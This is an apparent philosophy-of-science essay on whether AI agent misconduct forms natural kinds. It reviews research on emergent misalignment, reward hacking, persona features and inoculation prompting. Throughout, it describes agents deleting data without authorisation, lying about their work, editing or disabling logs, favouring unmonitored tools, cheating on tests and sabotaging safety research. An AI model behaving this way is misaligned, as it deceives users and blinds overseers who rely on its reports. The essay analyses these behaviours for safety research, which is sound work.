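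It's hard to find anything inside an action that has as much influence. What a deletion destroys, and whether it is reversible or authorised, depends on the server, the backups and earlier instructions. We could include these circumstances in the definition of a category, such as "unauthorised, irreversible deletion". All and only the members would then share a property, but we would have learned nothing about why their other properties occur together. Slater makes a related point about biological groups, that even if all and only the members of a group shared some property, it might not be the group's essence.

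Deception is a more promising case for the essentialist. An agent can deceive by making a false statement, by making a true but misleading one, or by leaving something out. These acts might share an intention to mislead, which could also explain why an agent that lies about a deletion then edits the log. But researchers can rarely establish that intention from a trace. Even if they found an internal feature that produced every deception by one model, a model with a different design might deceive without it.

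Michael Devitt defends essences in biology against this sort of doubt. He argues that generalisations about a species must be true because of something in the nature of its members, probably something largely genetic, and asks what else could explain them. Slater replies that there may be no single explanation of why properties cluster. For actions, part of the explanation will often lie outside the agent, in the permissions and tools people have given it.

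### Whether action has an aim of its own

Constitutivists hold that having a certain aim is essential to action, just as many philosophers think that aiming at truth is essential to belief. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Christine Korsgaard argues that the function of action is to make the person who acts into a unified agent, the author of what they do. J. David Velleman proposes that in acting we aim to do what makes sense to us, given how we understand ourselves.

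If either of them is right, some standards for judging actions come from the nature of action. Korsgaard compares an action to a house. A house that lets in the rain is a bad house, whatever the inspector's taste, because houses are for shelter. Similarly, an action that leaves the agent divided would be defective as an action.

David Enoch's "Agency, Shmagency" (2006) contains the best-known objection to constitutivism. Enoch imagines someone who does not care about meeting the standards of agency and is happy to be a "shmagent", who is like an agent but lacks the aim that constitutivists say agents must have. He asks why this person should want to be an agent instead. Similarly, the aim of chess is checkmate, but that gives me a reason to attack your king only if I have a reason to play chess.

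Velleman and Luca Ferrero reply that agency is not optional in the way chess is. Anyone who asks whether they have reason to be an agent is already deliberating, and deliberating is something agents do, so the shmagent cannot raise the question from outside agency. Enoch answers that even if I could not stop playing a game, it would not follow that I had any reason to try to win it.

This argument is mainly about where reasons come from. Enoch's objection is less damaging when the question is how to classify actions, because having a certain aim might mark a real difference between actions and other events even if it gave nobody a reason to pursue that aim. The reply from Velleman and Ferrero is also less useful for classification, because it establishes at most that people who ask about agency are agents, which leaves open whether a coding agent is one. If software doesn't aim at unity or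 self-understanding, a constitutivist could say that it performs only "shmactions", but safety researchers would still have to sort these into types. Even among human actions, an aim that they all share cannot distinguish one type, such as deleting, from another, such as deceiving.

### Property clusters and their causes

Richard Boyd's theory defines a natural kind by a cluster of properties that certain causes hold together, rather than by an essence. Boyd calls these causes "homeostatic" mechanisms, by analogy with the processes that keep a body's temperature steady. In a biological species, for example, interbreeding, shared selection pressures and limits on how embryos can develop keep the organisms similar. No member needs to have every property in the cluster, so a tiger born without stripes is still a tiger.

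Boyd includes causes because people use kinds to make predictions. Slater discusses Christopher Peacocke's example of a roulette wheel that we know to be fair. Even if the ball lands on red fifty times, we have no reason to expect red on the next spin. To expect it, we would need to think that something was making the ball land on red. Similarly, an auditor might find that an agent's last ten harmful deletions were all followed by false reports. If this was a coincidence, the auditor should not expect it to continue. But if the developers rewarded the agent in training for finishing quickly and reporting success, that could explain both the careless deletions and the false reports, and the auditor could expect more of both.

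On Boyd's theory, "concealment" could be a natural kind of agent behaviour. Its cluster might include false reports, deleted logs, denials under questioning and a preference for unmonitored tools. These would have to occur together more often than by chance, and something would have to cause them to do so, though an agent would not have to show all of them. If an agent deleted logs only to free disk space and made false reports only because it had lost track of its work, "concealment" would be a single name for unrelated faults. Finding out whether different forms of misconduct have common causes requires experiments on how models are trained.

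Slater thinks that Boyd relies too heavily on mechanisms. One difficulty, raised by Carl Craver, is how to decide when two mechanisms are of the same kind. The mechanisms that maintain liver cells in two people are separate objects, so Boyd has to say that they belong to one type. If a further mechanism makes them one type, the same question arises about that mechanism. If they are one type because they have the same kinds of parts, we need to know what makes those parts the same kind.

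Craver adds that investigators can lump cases together or split them apart depending on which mechanism they consider. Classifying actions by their causes therefore still requires a choice about how finely to divide them. For example, two models might falsely report that their code passed its tests, one because an automated checker in training rewarded any report containing the word "passed", and the other because human graders rewarded reports that sounded confident. At a general level the mechanism is the same, because both models were rewarded for appearing to succeed. An engineer who has to repair the training would treat them as two problems, while a regulator might reasonably treat them as one.

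Slater also objects that a mechanism may not keep a cluster together for long. The thermostat in his guest room, for example, holds the temperature steady only while it has power. He could build a robot to switch it back on whenever it failed, but then he would need to know what kept the robot working. Similarly, a flaw in training might keep several bad habits together in one version of a model, but the next update might remove only some of them.

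Slater also argues that a cluster can be stable without any mechanism that maintains it. Two species of fruit fly, *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, look almost identical but do not interbreed. If they belong to a larger kind, interbreeding cannot keep them alike. They resemble each other because they inherited the same features and nothing has yet made them diverge. Similarly, two coding agents that different companies built on one base model might share a habit only because both inherited it.

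Boyd's defenders can answer that reproduction is a mechanism, since it copies features from parents to offspring. Slater objects that reproduction also creates the variation on which natural selection works, so it is trivial to count it as a stabilising mechanism only when the features happen to stay the same. The defenders' answer works better for software, because developers can copy a model's numerical weights exactly. But if two companies train their copies further, the resulting agents can diverge much as species do.

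### Slater's stable clusters

Slater therefore drops the mechanisms and requires only that the cluster be stable. He illustrates this stability with five friends. If you see Peg, Quinn and Ralph at the mall, Sarah and Tim are probably there too. The friends may leave after a minute, but they tend to stay together. Slater calls this "cliquish" stability. A cluster has it if, for many of its smaller groups of properties, anything that has the smaller group probably has the whole cluster, and this would still be true if circumstances were different in various ways.

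This suits actions well. We can ask whether an agent that has ignored an instruction and switched off logging will probably give a false report too, and whether that would still be true if the user had phrased the task differently. It makes little sense to ask whether a deletion keeps its properties for long, because it is over in a moment.

Slater requires a cluster to survive only changes that are consistent with the laws of nature, and which of those changes are relevant depends on the field of inquiry. In an example Slater takes from Marc Lange, doctors want to know whether a heart attack would have been less serious if the patient had received epinephrine sooner, but not whether it would have been less serious if human beings had evolved differently. Fields can also differ in how many properties a cluster must contain and how reliably some must indicate the others.

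Slater describes being a natural kind as a status that a category has for certain purposes, so a category may be a natural kind for one field and not for another. An incident response team needs a cluster that would remain the same if the agent had a different prompt or different tools. A body that writes standards for the next ten years also needs the cluster to persist across several new generations of models. "Concealment" might meet the first requirement but not the second. Slater allows, however, that some categories, such as electrons, might be natural kinds for every field that could use them.

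This gives human interests a larger role than many realists would like. But Slater insists that people can be wrong about kinds, because people don't decide whether the properties cluster. If the response team finds that agents which switch off logging are no more likely than others to make false reports, this part of the cluster doesn't exist, however useful it would have been.

Slater's version is also easier to apply from outside a company. Researchers without access to a model's training can still run it many times and count how often the properties occur together. But they can't tell in advance when the pattern will break, because an update may remove its cause without their knowledge. Slater agrees that looking for mechanisms is a good way to find out whether a cluster is stable, and only denies that a kind must have a mechanism. Developers who can retrain a model can both count how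 often the properties occur together and look for the mechanism behind them.

### Free actions as a natural kind

Deery (2021), in *Free actions as a natural kind*, applies Boyd's theory to actions. Deery understands free will as the ability to act freely, and argues that free actions are a kind united by a cluster of properties. Deery starts with typical cases, in which people seem to display the most sophisticated goal-directed agency they ordinarily exercise, often where others hold them responsible. On this view, free actions are those with enough of the features these cases share, provided the features are related to one another and to the world in the right way.

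If this is correct, people can talk about free actions even when they are mistaken about them. Many people assume, for instance, that an action cannot be free if earlier events determined it. If that assumption were part of the meaning of "free", discovering that earlier events determine everything we do would show that nobody acts freely. On Deery's view, the discovery might instead show that people had a false belief about a real kind, as they did when they thought whales were fish. Deery therefore concludes that, by default, we have free will.

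Equifinality, the ability to reach the same end by different routes, is a feature of goal-directed agency that is especially relevant to software. Deery illustrates it with an example from the psychologist William James, who contrasted Romeo with iron filings. Filings drawn to a magnet press against a card placed in their way and go no further, whereas Romeo, finding a wall between himself and Juliet, climbs over it or looks for another way round. Deery notes that equifinality comes in degrees and that researchers have reported signs of it even in plants and bacteria.

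A coding agent that responded to a failed deletion by searching for other credentials would behave more like Romeo than like the filings. That would not show that it acted freely, since equifinality is only one feature and bacteria may have some of it.

Deery's argument is some of the best support for the realist because it allows the members of a kind of action to vary a great deal. Human interests still play a part, since the practice of holding people responsible helps determine which cases the inquiry starts from. Someone who started from the most efficient actions, or the most surprising ones, might find a different cluster. The argument also builds on the view that agents are a natural kind. If it succeeds, it establishes one broad category, and each narrower category in an action taxonomy would need its own evidence.

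### Categories that serve many inquirers

*Natural kinds as categorical bottlenecks* (Franklin-Hall 2014) takes a position between realism and conventionalism. It begins with a problem for realists, who say that natural kinds don't depend on us at all. They rely on the sciences to discover these kinds, but scientists' interests influence how they classify. Such interests may have shaped even the classification of the chemical elements. Robin Hendry suggests that if early chemists had cared more about the speed of reactions, they might have defined elements by atomic weight as well as atomic number. Scientists who cared only about how materials behave in a centrifuge might have classified them by density. If natural kinds are wholly independent of human interests, it would be remarkable luck that our particular interests led us to them.

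Realists might answer that successful prediction shows which interests are the right ones. Franklin-Hall replies that scientists with strange interests could be just as successful by their own standards, so their predictions would not reveal a mistake. A scientist who wanted to explain every detail of every object would put each object in its own category, while one who cared only about very coarse patterns would use far fewer categories than we do.

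Franklin-Hall considers only the aims of inquiry, such as prediction and explanation. If any purpose counted, three ceiling fans and a geranium would form a natural kind if people cared only about that group, which is absurd. On this account, natural kinds are the categories that serve actual inquirers well and would also serve most "neighbouring" inquirers, whose aims and mental abilities differ somewhat from ours. The categories need not be the best possible ones for any of these inquirers. Franklin-Hall calls them bottlenecks because many different purposes lead to the same category, as all the liquid in a bottle leaves through its neck.

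Bottlenecks exist partly because properties cluster, so inquirers interested in different properties will often pick out the same group. They also exist because some things have many uses. Neurons, for example, help to explain many behaviours in many animals, so scientists with quite different questions would all need the category. Constellations are not bottlenecks, because we could have divided up the night sky in other ways that were equally good for navigation, and neighbouring inquirers would prefer whichever division they had grown up with.

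A realist can object that the clusters and the many uses are what make a kind natural, and that neither depends on us. Franklin-Hall can reply that clusters are not tight enough to lead every inquirer to the same groups. For example, an animal's patterns of dental wear may be more like those of members of another species living nearby than those of some members of its own. Somebody also has to decide how different an inquirer can be and still count as a neighbour, and Franklin-Hall accepts that this limit depends on us. The account also depends on the value judgement that science should leave later generations categories they can use even if their interests have changed.

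We can apply this to agent actions by asking how many different questions a category would help answer. In the example of the two managers, neither sorting is a bottleneck, because each helps only one of them. Sorting by reversibility would help many other inquirers, because it bears on how long a recovery will take, how large an insurer's losses will be, and how much damage a mistaken approval can do. "Irreversible change to stored data" is therefore a good candidate, as long as inquirers specify which backups were available.

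"False report about its own work" is another strong candidate. An engineer needs to know when an agent's account of an error is unreliable, a user needs to know whether to believe an agent that says data is lost, and a researcher who scores agents by their final messages needs to know how often those messages are wrong. Coders can also check a report against the trace without deciding what the agent intended. "Deception" would be more informative if coders could establish intent, but inquirers who doubt that software has intentions would have no use for it.

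The root causes in the Texas A&M team's codebook currently have a weaker claim to be natural kinds, because they help only modestly in predicting harm. If they help engineers choose a defence but are of little use to most neighbouring inquirers, they are what Franklin-Hall calls "neutral" kinds. "First-party operational loss", which an insurance analysis used for the Replit deletion, is probably neutral too. A category that helps nobody, such as commands with an even number of characters, would be "pathological".

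Researchers could make this test more exact by asking teams with different questions to predict the outcomes they study, first without a category and then with it. If the category is a bottleneck, adding it should reduce most teams' prediction errors. But the result would depend on which teams were invited. Agreement among teams that all worked for companies selling agents would be weaker evidence than agreement that also included insurers, accident investigators and customers whose data had been lost.

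Some of the neighbouring inquirers will live in the future, which counts against categories closely tied to current software. The category "tool-call formatting error" is useful to many people now, but it would lose most of its uses if agents stopped calling tools that way. People will probably still want to know whether an agent's change can be undone and whether its report is true.

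## What training experiments show about misconduct as a category

A category can be useful to many inquirers and still be a poor guide to what an agent will do next. Misconduct is a good category to test because taxonomies often group deception, sabotage and harmful advice under it. If misconduct is a natural kind, it should be projectible, so a model that has learned one form of it should be more likely to show the others. Researchers can check this by training a model on one form of misconduct and testing it for others.

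### From insecure code to broad misconduct

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a small set of new examples. In each example a user asked for help with Python code, and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. Afterwards, when people asked about things unrelated to programming, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad bad behaviour that appears after a model is trained on one narrow kind. In another version, the users asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. The assistant still wrote insecure code, but the original tests found no emergent misalignment.

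Other narrow training sets have the same effect. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and another language model graded every response from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. Responses counted as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Between 17% and 35% of responses were misaligned. When the same models were trained on good advice in the same fields, the figure stayed below 0.5%, so the misalignment came from the bad advice rather than from fine-tuning itself.

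Fine-tuning may cause broad misalignment partly by undoing a model's earlier safety training. This cannot be the whole explanation, because *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the effect in models that never had safety training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that people had posted on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the most upvoted answers also did, to a lesser degree. Some of what these tests measure may therefore have nothing to do with learning to misbehave.

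The spread also has limits. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that their misaligned models had become more likely to answer innocent questions harmfully, but a standard test showed no strong change in their compliance with harmful requests. Most taxonomies would count both kinds of response as misconduct.

### The case for a single kind

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers can average a misaligned model's activations over its bad responses, subtract the average for its good responses, and treat the result as a direction. To compare the directions *a* and *b* from two models, they calculate the cosine similarity, (*a* · *b*)/(|*a*| |*b*|). This is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Because the lists are so long, two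 directions chosen at random would have a similarity close to 0.

Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) extracted directions from models they had misaligned with different training sets. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8, but disputes what Soligo's team concluded from them. If training on bad medical advice and training on bad financial advice change a model in nearly the same way, it is natural to suppose that the model represents both as cases of one thing.

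Researchers have also changed activations directly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* identifies a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of activation that can move a model toward or away from misconduct. Vetter and colleagues looked for similar features in their four models. One feature in Google's Gemma 3 27B activates on attempts to elicit an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant. When the team strengthened it in a well-behaved copy of the model, 62% of responses were misaligned, compared with at most 35% after training on bad advice. In the other three models, features picked for their apparent link with misconduct produced misaligned responses 2% to 5% of the time on average, compared with 0.2% or less for features picked at random.

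This is the kind of evidence that Boyd's property-cluster theory requires, since it identifies something that causes different forms of misconduct to occur together. But there may be several causes. The three strongest features in Gemma 2 9B produced different sorts of misconduct in answer to the same question: delusions of grandeur, rigid rules about how men and women should behave, and speeches to rally a crowd. Also, the features that were best at causing misalignment were not always the best at removing it.

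Soligo and colleagues (2026) argued that a model trained on bad medical advice learns to be bad in general more easily than it learns to give only bad medical advice. As *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises the argument, the general solution fits the training examples more closely, is more stable and has more influence over the model's predictions about ordinary text. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that Kaczér and colleagues tried several ways of letting a model learn the narrow misconduct without the broad kind, and that none worked perfectly.

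Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to give risky financial advice without also behaving badly elsewhere. They trained versions of a model on such advice, varying how fast it learned at different stages. No version fitted the training examples as well as the others while behaving much better elsewhere. A model that misbehaves only in its financial advice could still exist, because they varied only the learning schedule, for one model and one set of advice.

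This argument resembles Imafuku's proposal to give more weight to properties with shorter descriptions. "Bad" seems to have a shorter description in the model's internal language than "bad only about medicine". The length of a description depends on the language, just as it depends on the choice of universal computer in Imafuku's proposal, and these models learned their language from human writing.

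### The case against

Li and colleagues noticed that the training sets with similar directions all had the same format, with a user asking for advice and an assistant giving it. They trained two models, Olmo-3.1-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, on sets with different formats and extracted directions from both. One set contained unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some sets as programming tasks without changing their content.

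| Training sets compared | Model | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice and financial advice | Olmo | 0.77 |
| Medical advice and insecure code | Olmo | −0.04 |
| Medical advice and unpopular tastes | Qwen | 0.80 |
| Medical advice and the same advice written as code | Qwen | 0.46 |
| Medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | Qwen | −0.12 |

The direction for bad medical advice is closer here to the one for odd musical tastes than to the one for bad medical advice in another format. Someone who thinks misconduct is a single kind can point out that 0.46 is still far from chance, so content has some effect. But in Olmo, the direction for insecure code, the original example of emergent misalignment, is unrelated to the one for bad medical advice.

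After training on bad medical advice, Olmo gave misaligned responses 4.5% of the time. When the team then removed that model's own direction, the rate fell to 1.3%, but when they instead removed the direction found in the insecure-code model, it rose to 15.3%. An engineer who assumed that misalignment has a single direction, and removed the insecure-code one to fix the medical-advice model, would have made it worse.

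Li and colleagues also argue that misconduct spreads through ordinary generalisation, which people can predict before training. They collected 822 prompts from real users that a model could answer harmfully. For each prompt, they measured how far the original model's activations were from its average activations on the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and had another language model score how evil its responses were. Responses to prompts farther from the training data tended to be less evil. The average Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training set, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

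Distance would probably predict the response to any single prompt less well, because the team grouped up to 20 prompts at similar distances and reported the layer with the best correlation. Even a weaker relationship would be hard to explain if the model had simply turned bad. When Li and colleagues told models to be evil in a prompt, the average correlation with distance was close to zero.

Format affects the strength of the effect as well as its direction. In every case, rewriting a training set from advice into code, or from code into advice, reduced the misalignment it caused, by 52.5% on average. The effect also varies among examples that researchers had given the same label. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* reports that training on one selection of 5% of the bad examples led to misalignment rates of up to 60%, while training on a different 5% led to only 20%.

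Rao and colleagues found that an apparent recovery from misalignment depended largely on a superficial feature of the training data, the length of the answers. They alternately trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad and good financial advice. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed to correct the model's behaviour, and it stayed well behaved through another round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the team made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. Changes inside the model that earlier researchers had linked to the onset of misalignment did not consistently match its behaviour. The study did reproduce emergent misalignment, though it mainly covers one model and one training set. It means that anyone who reports a sudden change in a model's character has to rule out a change in answer length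 as the explanation.

Misconduct can also be broad in content but narrow in the circumstances that bring it out. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When someone was bored on a road trip, the model gave no misaligned answers, but when the person was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. A model trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code behaved well on ordinary questions, but gave misaligned answers 22% of the time when it had to format them as Python strings. On Slater's account, a cluster has to survive the changes of circumstance that matter to the inquirer. These clusters survive when the subject changes, but not when the prompt lacks a reminder of the training data.

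### Smaller kinds within misconduct

If misconduct in general is an unreliable category, narrower categories might be more reliable. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 training sets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and abusive content. They excluded test items from the same field as the training set. They recorded the shift in each behaviour as (*r′* − *r*)/(1 − *r*), where *r* is the rate of the behaviour before fine-tuning and *r′* is the rate afterwards. A rise from 50% to 75% is therefore a shift of 0.5, because it is half of the largest possible rise.

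The usual eight questions were a good measure of how much a model had changed overall (correlation 0.84), but a poorer measure of which behaviours had changed, leaving 40.5% of the variation between profiles unexplained. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour. Training on insecure code produced an average score of zero on the questions across the eight models, but shifted discrimination by an average of 0.18.

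The overall score accounted for 76% to 79% of the variation in hostility to humanity, hallucination and abusive content, but only 28% of the variation in deception. The first three look more like parts of one cluster, while deception seems to vary partly on its own. However, deception was already common before fine-tuning, at rates of 46% to 70%, so a modest rise could produce a large shift. Each combination also had just one training run. Fine-tuning hardly affected two recent models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B. For Qwen3.8-27B, this may be because the fine-tuning method left much of the network unchanged.

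Reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in a training task's scoring to get a high score, is another candidate for a narrower kind. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two models on varied coding tasks that rewarded cheating. The models went on to cheat in new tasks with a different structure but did not become egregiously misaligned. For these models, "reward hacking" was projectible from one task to another, but the broader category of misconduct was not.

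A pluralist realist would expect something like this, since several real categories can overlap without forming one large kind. It also makes a single misalignment rate less useful to report, because two models can have the same rate for different reasons and need different fixes.

### When a label changes what it classifies

The words people use for conduct can influence that conduct, whereas the experiments so far treat a category as something researchers apply after the fact. In *Making Up People*, an essay in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Ian Hacking called the people whom scientists classify "moving targets" because investigating them changes them. Tsou (2025) describes this "looping effect" as a causal feedback loop in which the meaning of a classification changes the people it covers, and researchers then have to revise the classification. Categories that behave this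 way are called interactive kinds.

Hacking drew on Anscombe's idea that people act intentionally only under some description. A new description gives them new things to do or to be. But looping does not require people to understand their label. A child with autism who does not speak may know nothing of the diagnosis but still develop differently because it led adults to choose a special school. Labels could likewise affect a language model, whether or not it understands them, if they affect how people train and use it.

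Khalidi argues, against Hacking, that interactive kinds are also found outside human beings. Once people recognise a breed of dog, breeders select for its typical features, the dogs change, and breeders may then have to revise the standard. When doctors classify a bacterium as harmful, they attack it with drugs, resistant strains survive, and the category expands to include them, but nobody would conclude from this that the bacterium was a convention. Fagerberg, in *Reactive Natural Kinds and Varieties of Dependence*, argues that many kinds of disease are, at first sight, both natural and reactive to classification. So even if labels change how AI models behave, the categories could still be real.

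In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether the text about AI in a language model's training data affects how the model behaves. They trained small models from scratch, varying only that text, and asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of invented situations. A model trained on the usual mixture of web text chose the bad action 45% of the time. The rate was 31% when the team filtered out most discussion of AI, 9% when they instead added documents about AI systems that behaved well, and 51% when they added documents about systems that behaved badly.

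The added documents covered the same situations as the questions, so the models might have learned particular answers. To check, the researchers used a second set of questions about situations the documents did not cover. Documents about good behaviour still reduced bad choices on these, from 40% to 6%, but documents about bad behaviour made no difference. After further safety training, the model trained on extra accounts of misconduct chose bad actions less often than the one trained on the usual mixture. Training on descriptions of bad behaviour therefore does not always make a model behave worse.

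This is only half of Hacking's loop. In the other half, people would revise their categories because the models had changed. That could easily happen if researchers publish a taxonomy of AI misconduct, developers train the next models on web data that includes it, and those models behave differently as a result. The researchers would then have new behaviour to classify, some of it caused by their own taxonomy.

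### Telling a model that reward hacking is acceptable

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The models learned to cheat on coding tasks, a behaviour known as reward hacking, and then misbehaved in other ways, including sabotaging safety research. When the training instructions labelled reward hacking as acceptable, the models still cheated, but learning to cheat no longer led to other misconduct. Researchers call this relabelling inoculation prompting.

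If this is right, the same cheating affects a model differently depending on how the instructions describe it. That fits Anscombe's example of the man at the pump, whose single action has several descriptions. A model that exploits a faulty test is following its instructions if they permit the exploit, but otherwise it is breaching them, and training that rewards the breach may also reward disregard for instructions in general.

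In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether a model could learn the new label beforehand. They used Llama-3.3-70B and 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that cheating was rewarded. First they repeated the prompt experiment. Models that learned to cheat without the reassuring prompt had average misconduct scores between 0.25 and 0.36 across a range of tests, where higher is worse. Those that learned to cheat with the prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

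The researchers then trained Llama on about 56,000 artificial documents, such as news articles, that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model adopted this view by every measure of belief they tried. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debate and approved of its own cheating. But once it had learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than the models that had read no such documents. Each group had only four or five runs, but the two ranges do not overlap, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. One of the tests already showed some misconduct before the model learned to cheat, but the groups still differ when that test is left out.

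The Llama model classified reward hacking as acceptable whenever someone raised the subject, but it generalised from reward hacking as if it were wrong. This suggests that asking a model is an unreliable way to find out how it categorises actions.

Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an old one. To test this, they wrote about 19,000 documents saying that reward hackers favor consequentialist answers to moral questions, judging actions by their results. Models trained on these documents and then taught to cheat gave more consequentialist answers. Neither the documents nor the cheating had much effect alone. The explanation is plausible, but the experiments used one model, one set of tasks and very little text compared with the model's earlier training data. More documents, or documents about the particular cheats in these tasks,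 might have broken the old association.

The prompt has not worked for everyone. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated Anthropic's work using models with public weights, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models learned to cheat, but the cheating spread to other misconduct inconsistently. When the team compared six prompts on one small model, they found no clear benefit from permission, and the prompt that asked the model to cheat had the highest average rate of misconduct. In a later exchange, Golechha and colleagues agreed that low rates and wide error bars make it hard to conclude much from this result. They also later thought that they had reduced the spread by using a setting that keeps a model close to its original behaviour. If so, the experiment was a weak test of whether permission prevents the spread.

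Golechha and colleagues wonder whether weaker open models link reward hacking with wrongdoing less strongly than Anthropic's Claude models do. If so, permission would make little difference to the weaker models, because they had not classified the behaviour as wrong. That would also help explain why Yudelson and Ivanov's models cheated without becoming worse in other ways.

Dubiński and colleagues found a different limit in several experiments that used fine-tuning on fixed examples. Inoculation prompts prevented misconduct on ordinary questions, but the misconduct came back when a later prompt resembled the one from training, even if the later prompt had the opposite meaning. If the model had only learned that the behaviour was acceptable, a sentence forbidding the behaviour should not have triggered it, so at least part of the effect must come from the model associating misconduct with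 particular wording. The problem was smaller when models trained on their own outputs or on examples that included reasoning, which is closer to what Anthropic does.

### A division in nature or in human writing

Even a perfectly consistent direction for misconduct in a model's internal representations would not establish that misconduct is an objective category. Language models learn from what people write, and people condemn cruelty, fraud and careless medical advice in similar terms. Representing these things together would help a model predict human writing, even if the condemnation were all they had in common. A model trained on British cookbooks would probably have an internal representation of British cuts of beef, but this would not show that British cuts are more objective than American ones.

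Some of the evidence supports this suspicion. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the text that most strongly activated the features behind misalignment, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. The documents were a stand-in for training data that the companies have not published. Villains in fiction tend to be bad in many ways at once, so a model that imitated them would be too. However, training models on the stories themselves did not reliably cause misalignment, while training them on the same content did after a language model had rewritten it as questions and answers. The experiment did not establish whether the format or the language model's phrasing made the difference. Zhang's chemistry answers suggest it was the format, since people wrote them and they also caused misalignment.

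The model's unpopular tastes are harder for a realist to explain. Enjoying an out-of-tune recorder hurts nobody, so a category of harmful or deceptive acts would leave it out, while a category of things people disapprove of might well include it. A realist could answer that the model has learned to give whatever answer people would not want, and that this contrariness is a real disposition. But then the kind is contrariness, not misconduct, and what falls under it depends on what people want.

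A category need not be conventional just because a model learned it from text, though. Models also learn about gold from text, and gold is not a convention. If dishonest people are in fact more likely to be cruel, accurate writing about people would reflect that pattern, and a model could learn it. The pattern would be a fact about human character, and it might not hold for software where software differs from people.

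A category can also begin as a convention and still have effects, as marriage does. The steering experiments show that a grouping that began as a habit of human writers can become an internal cause of a model's behavior. The grouping's origin may not matter for predicting what that model will do next week, but it matters more for writing a taxonomy for future models, because developers could weaken a grouping that depends on the training text by choosing different text.

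Researchers could separate the two explanations by changing the associations in a model's training text before it learns anything else. Jose and Stastny cite Chloe Li and colleagues (2026), who used documents to link a taste in cheese with pro-American values and found that training a model in one could then produce the other. This shows that writing can create a cluster with no basis in nature, but not that the existing clusters were created that way. To test that, researchers would have to remove an association, for example by training models on text that never connects insecure code with malice. If training on insecure code then no longer caused broad misconduct, the connection would have come from the text. If it still caused broad misconduct, human writers could not be the only source of the connection.

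Researchers could also compare models trained on the writing of communities with different rules. Suppose one community condemns an act that another permits, and the act does equal harm in both. If training models to perform the act led to other misconduct only in the models trained on the condemning community's writing, that would favour the conventionalist view. An easier experiment would measure how strongly several existing models associate reward hacking with wrongdoing, then test whether the strength of that association predicts how much other misconduct appears after they learn to reward hack.

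The best evidence for a division in nature would come from agents that had read no human writing and had learned only by acting in simulated worlds. Deleting logs, reporting falsely and avoiding monitored tools all make it harder for a supervisor to correct an agent. If an agent rewarded for one of these began to do the others, the acts would be grouped by what they achieve, not by what people call them. This group would probably be much narrower than misconduct, since nothing would connect it with praise for Nazis or bad medical advice. The experiment would also need a control group of agents rewarded equally for some harmless trick, in case success at anything makes an agent more likely to try all three.

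## Categories that depend on rules and value judgements

An agent in a simulated world without people could delete logs, but it could not commit unauthorised access, because nobody there could grant or refuse permission. Many other categories in action taxonomies also depend on people. "Unauthorised access" and "exceeding the task" depend on rules that people make, and "deceptive" and "reckless" seem to depend on value judgements too.

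### Actions that exist because of rules

The philosopher John Searle distinguishes rules that regulate an existing activity from constitutive rules, which make an activity possible. Traffic rules regulate driving, which people could do without them, while the rules of chess make it possible to castle. Searle gives constitutive rules the form "X counts as Y in context C". As Smit and Buekens (2023) explain, X is the natural object, Y is the role an institution gives it, and C is the context in which it has that role. For example, a piece of printed paper (X) counts as a twenty-dollar bill (Y) in the United States (C).

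In *Social Ontology*, Searle (2006) compares a banknote with a knife. The knife cuts because of its physical structure, whereas the banknote buys things only because people collectively accept it as money. Searle also imagines a community that builds a wall around its homes. At first the wall keeps people out because it is hard to climb. If it crumbles to a line of stones, it keeps people out only if they still accept it as a boundary. AI agents meet both kinds of boundary. A firewall can block an agent even if the agent ignores its instructions, but an instruction to stay inside a test network works only if the agent follows it.

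For unauthorised access, X might be the opening of a customer database. C would be a setting in which the database's owner decides who may open it and has not given the agent permission. If the owner had agreed, the same command would have been authorised. Lack of permission alone is not enough, since a hiker who crosses land that nobody owns has no permission either, but does not trespass.

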